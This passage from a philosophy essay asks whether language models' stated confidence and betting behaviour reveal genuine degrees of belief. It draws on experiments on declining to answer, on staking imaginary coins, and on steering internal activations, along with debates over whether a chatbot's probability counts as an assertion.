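This comes closer than any comparison of answers to showing that confidence causes behaviour, as a realist about credences would expect. But part of the result may come from how Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions. They ranked the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to decline. Activity that widens this gap will tend to make the model decline less, whether or not that activity represents confidence in the answer. The first-round measurements avoid this problem, because the models could not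 yet decline.

These models declined far more readily than Wang and colleagues' models did. Kumaran and colleagues had encouraged them to decline by telling them in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In the last stage, they told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated figure, and the models adjusted accordingly. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so their models would have had to work out the threshold.

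Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what a stated confidence measures. A model answered a question, rated its confidence, and was only then told that it had to decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The rating was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, since in most cases a right answer was rated higher than a wrong one only slightly more often than chance. The rating was much better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. The probabilities of the answer tokens had no such bias towards commitment and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

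This could happen even if the rating reflects only the model's estimate of the truth. If a model shows every answer that it rates above 70 per cent, the ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, however badly they predict whether its answers are right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. Four models that reason at length before answering showed the same pattern.

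The ratings fit Ramsey's idea of belief as readiness to act, because they predict whether the model will act on its answer. But a credence should also follow the evidence, and the ratings do this badly. That is a problem for a user who wants to know whether an answer is correct. It is less damaging to the idea that the ratings express beliefs, since a child who is sure there is a werewolf in the closet also acts consistently on a belief held for poor reasons.

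### Coins that buy nothing

In these experiments the points and penalties exist only in the text. A chatbot cannot spend what it wins, so an imaginary stake may make no difference. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this in a small pilot study. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer mathematical questions correctly. In half the runs they only made predictions. In the other half they also staked up to 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million and were told to finish with as many as possible.

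The predictions were right 81.5 per cent of the time with stakes and 79.1 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of the stake was more informative.

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

A model had to spread its coins over 150 predictions in each round, so a large stake on one left less for the others, which makes the stakes a natural way to rank predictions. But the table probably overstates how closely the stakes followed confidence. In later rounds the models had more to stake, because their bankrolls had grown, and their predictions had improved from about 75 to 87 per cent correct. Predictions with larger stakes would therefore be correct more often even if a model spread its coins evenly within each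 round.

Todasco did not ask for stated probabilities, which might have contained the same information as the stakes. As in the stack of cards example for de Finetti's penalty, a bet can stand in for a number. The stake here may have been just another way to record the model's confidence, with no real gain or loss attached.

### Is "25 per cent" an assertion?

When Ruth tells her viewers that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, she asserts something. How a chatbot would bet does not affect whether it also asserts something when it writes that a patient has a 25 per cent chance of kidney disease.

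A common argument that a chatbot asserts nothing when it states a probability starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held in 1957 that a speaker who means something intends to affect the hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model produces text without any such intention. The model produces likely sequences of words, and readers supply the intention out of habit. If so, a chatbot that says "25 per cent" is not making an assertion, just as a man who says "It's raining" to test his microphone is not making one.

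An interpretationist can reply that whether a chatbot has intentions depends on how well attributing them predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder quote a criterion from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires just when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If a user misreads 25 per cent as 75 and the chatbot corrects the mistake, the simplest hypothesis that predicts this behaviour may be that it wants the user to know the right figure. A pretrained model continuing a doctor's notes would not meet the criterion in the same way, because it would just as readily continue a text that left the mistake uncorrected.

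This reply has some force, but the betting experiments do not establish it. They give the model a goal and check whether its choices fit a belief, whereas an intention to inform depends on what the model aims for when nobody has specified a payoff.

Other philosophers explain assertion by responsibility instead of intention. Anna's brother, for example, can hold her to what she said. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it for getting them wrong. Training for accuracy may give a chatbot's sentences that function. But a user's complaint does not sanction the chatbot, so in their view it still does not assert. They add that people can use a system to make their own assertions. The Weather Channel's largely automatic forecasts for the eighth day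 ahead are a plausible example, since the channel published them and had to answer for them. A hospital that sends patients a chatbot's estimates would be in the same position. A developer who warns users not to rely on a general chatbot's answers has taken on much less responsibility.

The objection about intention seems less secure than the one about responsibility, because it relies on a claim about what the model lacks internally, and the evidence on that is changing. The objection about responsibility would still apply even if a model had beliefs and wanted to share them.

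In either case, whether the number is a choice depends on whether the model picks it for its consequences, not on whether we call it an assertion. There is some evidence on this. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, the confidence that models stated hardly changed. In one version of their prompt, Yamin and colleagues told models that a squared penalty, like de Finetti's, would apply to the stated probability. This changed the numbers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as little as repeating the question did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's considerably more.

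A model whose stated probability does not change when it is offered a bet looks more like someone simply reporting an opinion than like the students in Pittsburgh. However, a squared penalty gives the model no reason to answer dishonestly, so it cannot show what the model would do if dishonesty were rewarded. Healy and Kagel's rule, which rewards exaggeration, would be a better test.

### What the bets can show about belief

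On an interpretationist view, a model has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behavior well, which is what the experiments test. If attributing one degree of belief about the patient to GPT-5.6 Terra predicts its answers to sixteen questions, including kinds of question not used to fit the formula, there is a good case that it has that degree of belief. The case is poor for Gemma 3 4B, and there may be no definite answer for models in between. Interpretationists can accept this gradual boundary because predictive success comes in degrees.

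They still have to explain why the spreadsheet, which would pass with a perfect score, doesn't have beliefs. One answer is that its success is too narrow. It could not switch from kidneys to werewolves, and a description of its formula would predict its output better than attributing beliefs to it would. Nobody has such a description for a model that handles all three domains, and attributing beliefs to the model makes it much easier to predict.

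The method also resembles Elliott's proposal to find out what a robot believes by holding its beliefs fixed and varying its desires. Smolin and Wilder keep the patient fixed and vary the stated values of the outcomes. But an instruction to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm may not give the model a new desire. The model may only want to follow instructions, or it may want nothing and produce the answer that fits.

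It is also unclear what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two conversations with the same model can reach different degrees of belief about one patient, much as two doctors from the same medical school can. Still, what the model wrote in one conversation helps to predict what it will write in the other.

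A primitivist will regard the same findings as evidence of a state, not as what having the state consists in. Sixteen consistent answers are useful but indirect evidence, because a model could in principle produce them by calculating afresh each time. Interventions inside the model are stronger evidence. Kumaran found a direction in the internal activity of a version of Google's Gemma 4 that was specific to the model's stated confidence. Moving the activity along that direction changed whether the model later kept its answer. The model's internal state also contained information about what it would decide before it was told that it would have to make a decision.

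That is roughly what one would expect if a single state produced both the report and the decision, as Christensen supposed that a single state produces a frightened man's fear, words and bets. But the state that Kumaran found was more closely related to the coming decision than to whether the answer was right. A primitivist who thinks that credences respond to evidence could reasonably call it resolve instead of confidence. An experimenter could test which it is by giving the model strong new evidence against its answer and checking whether the state changed before anyone offered a choice.
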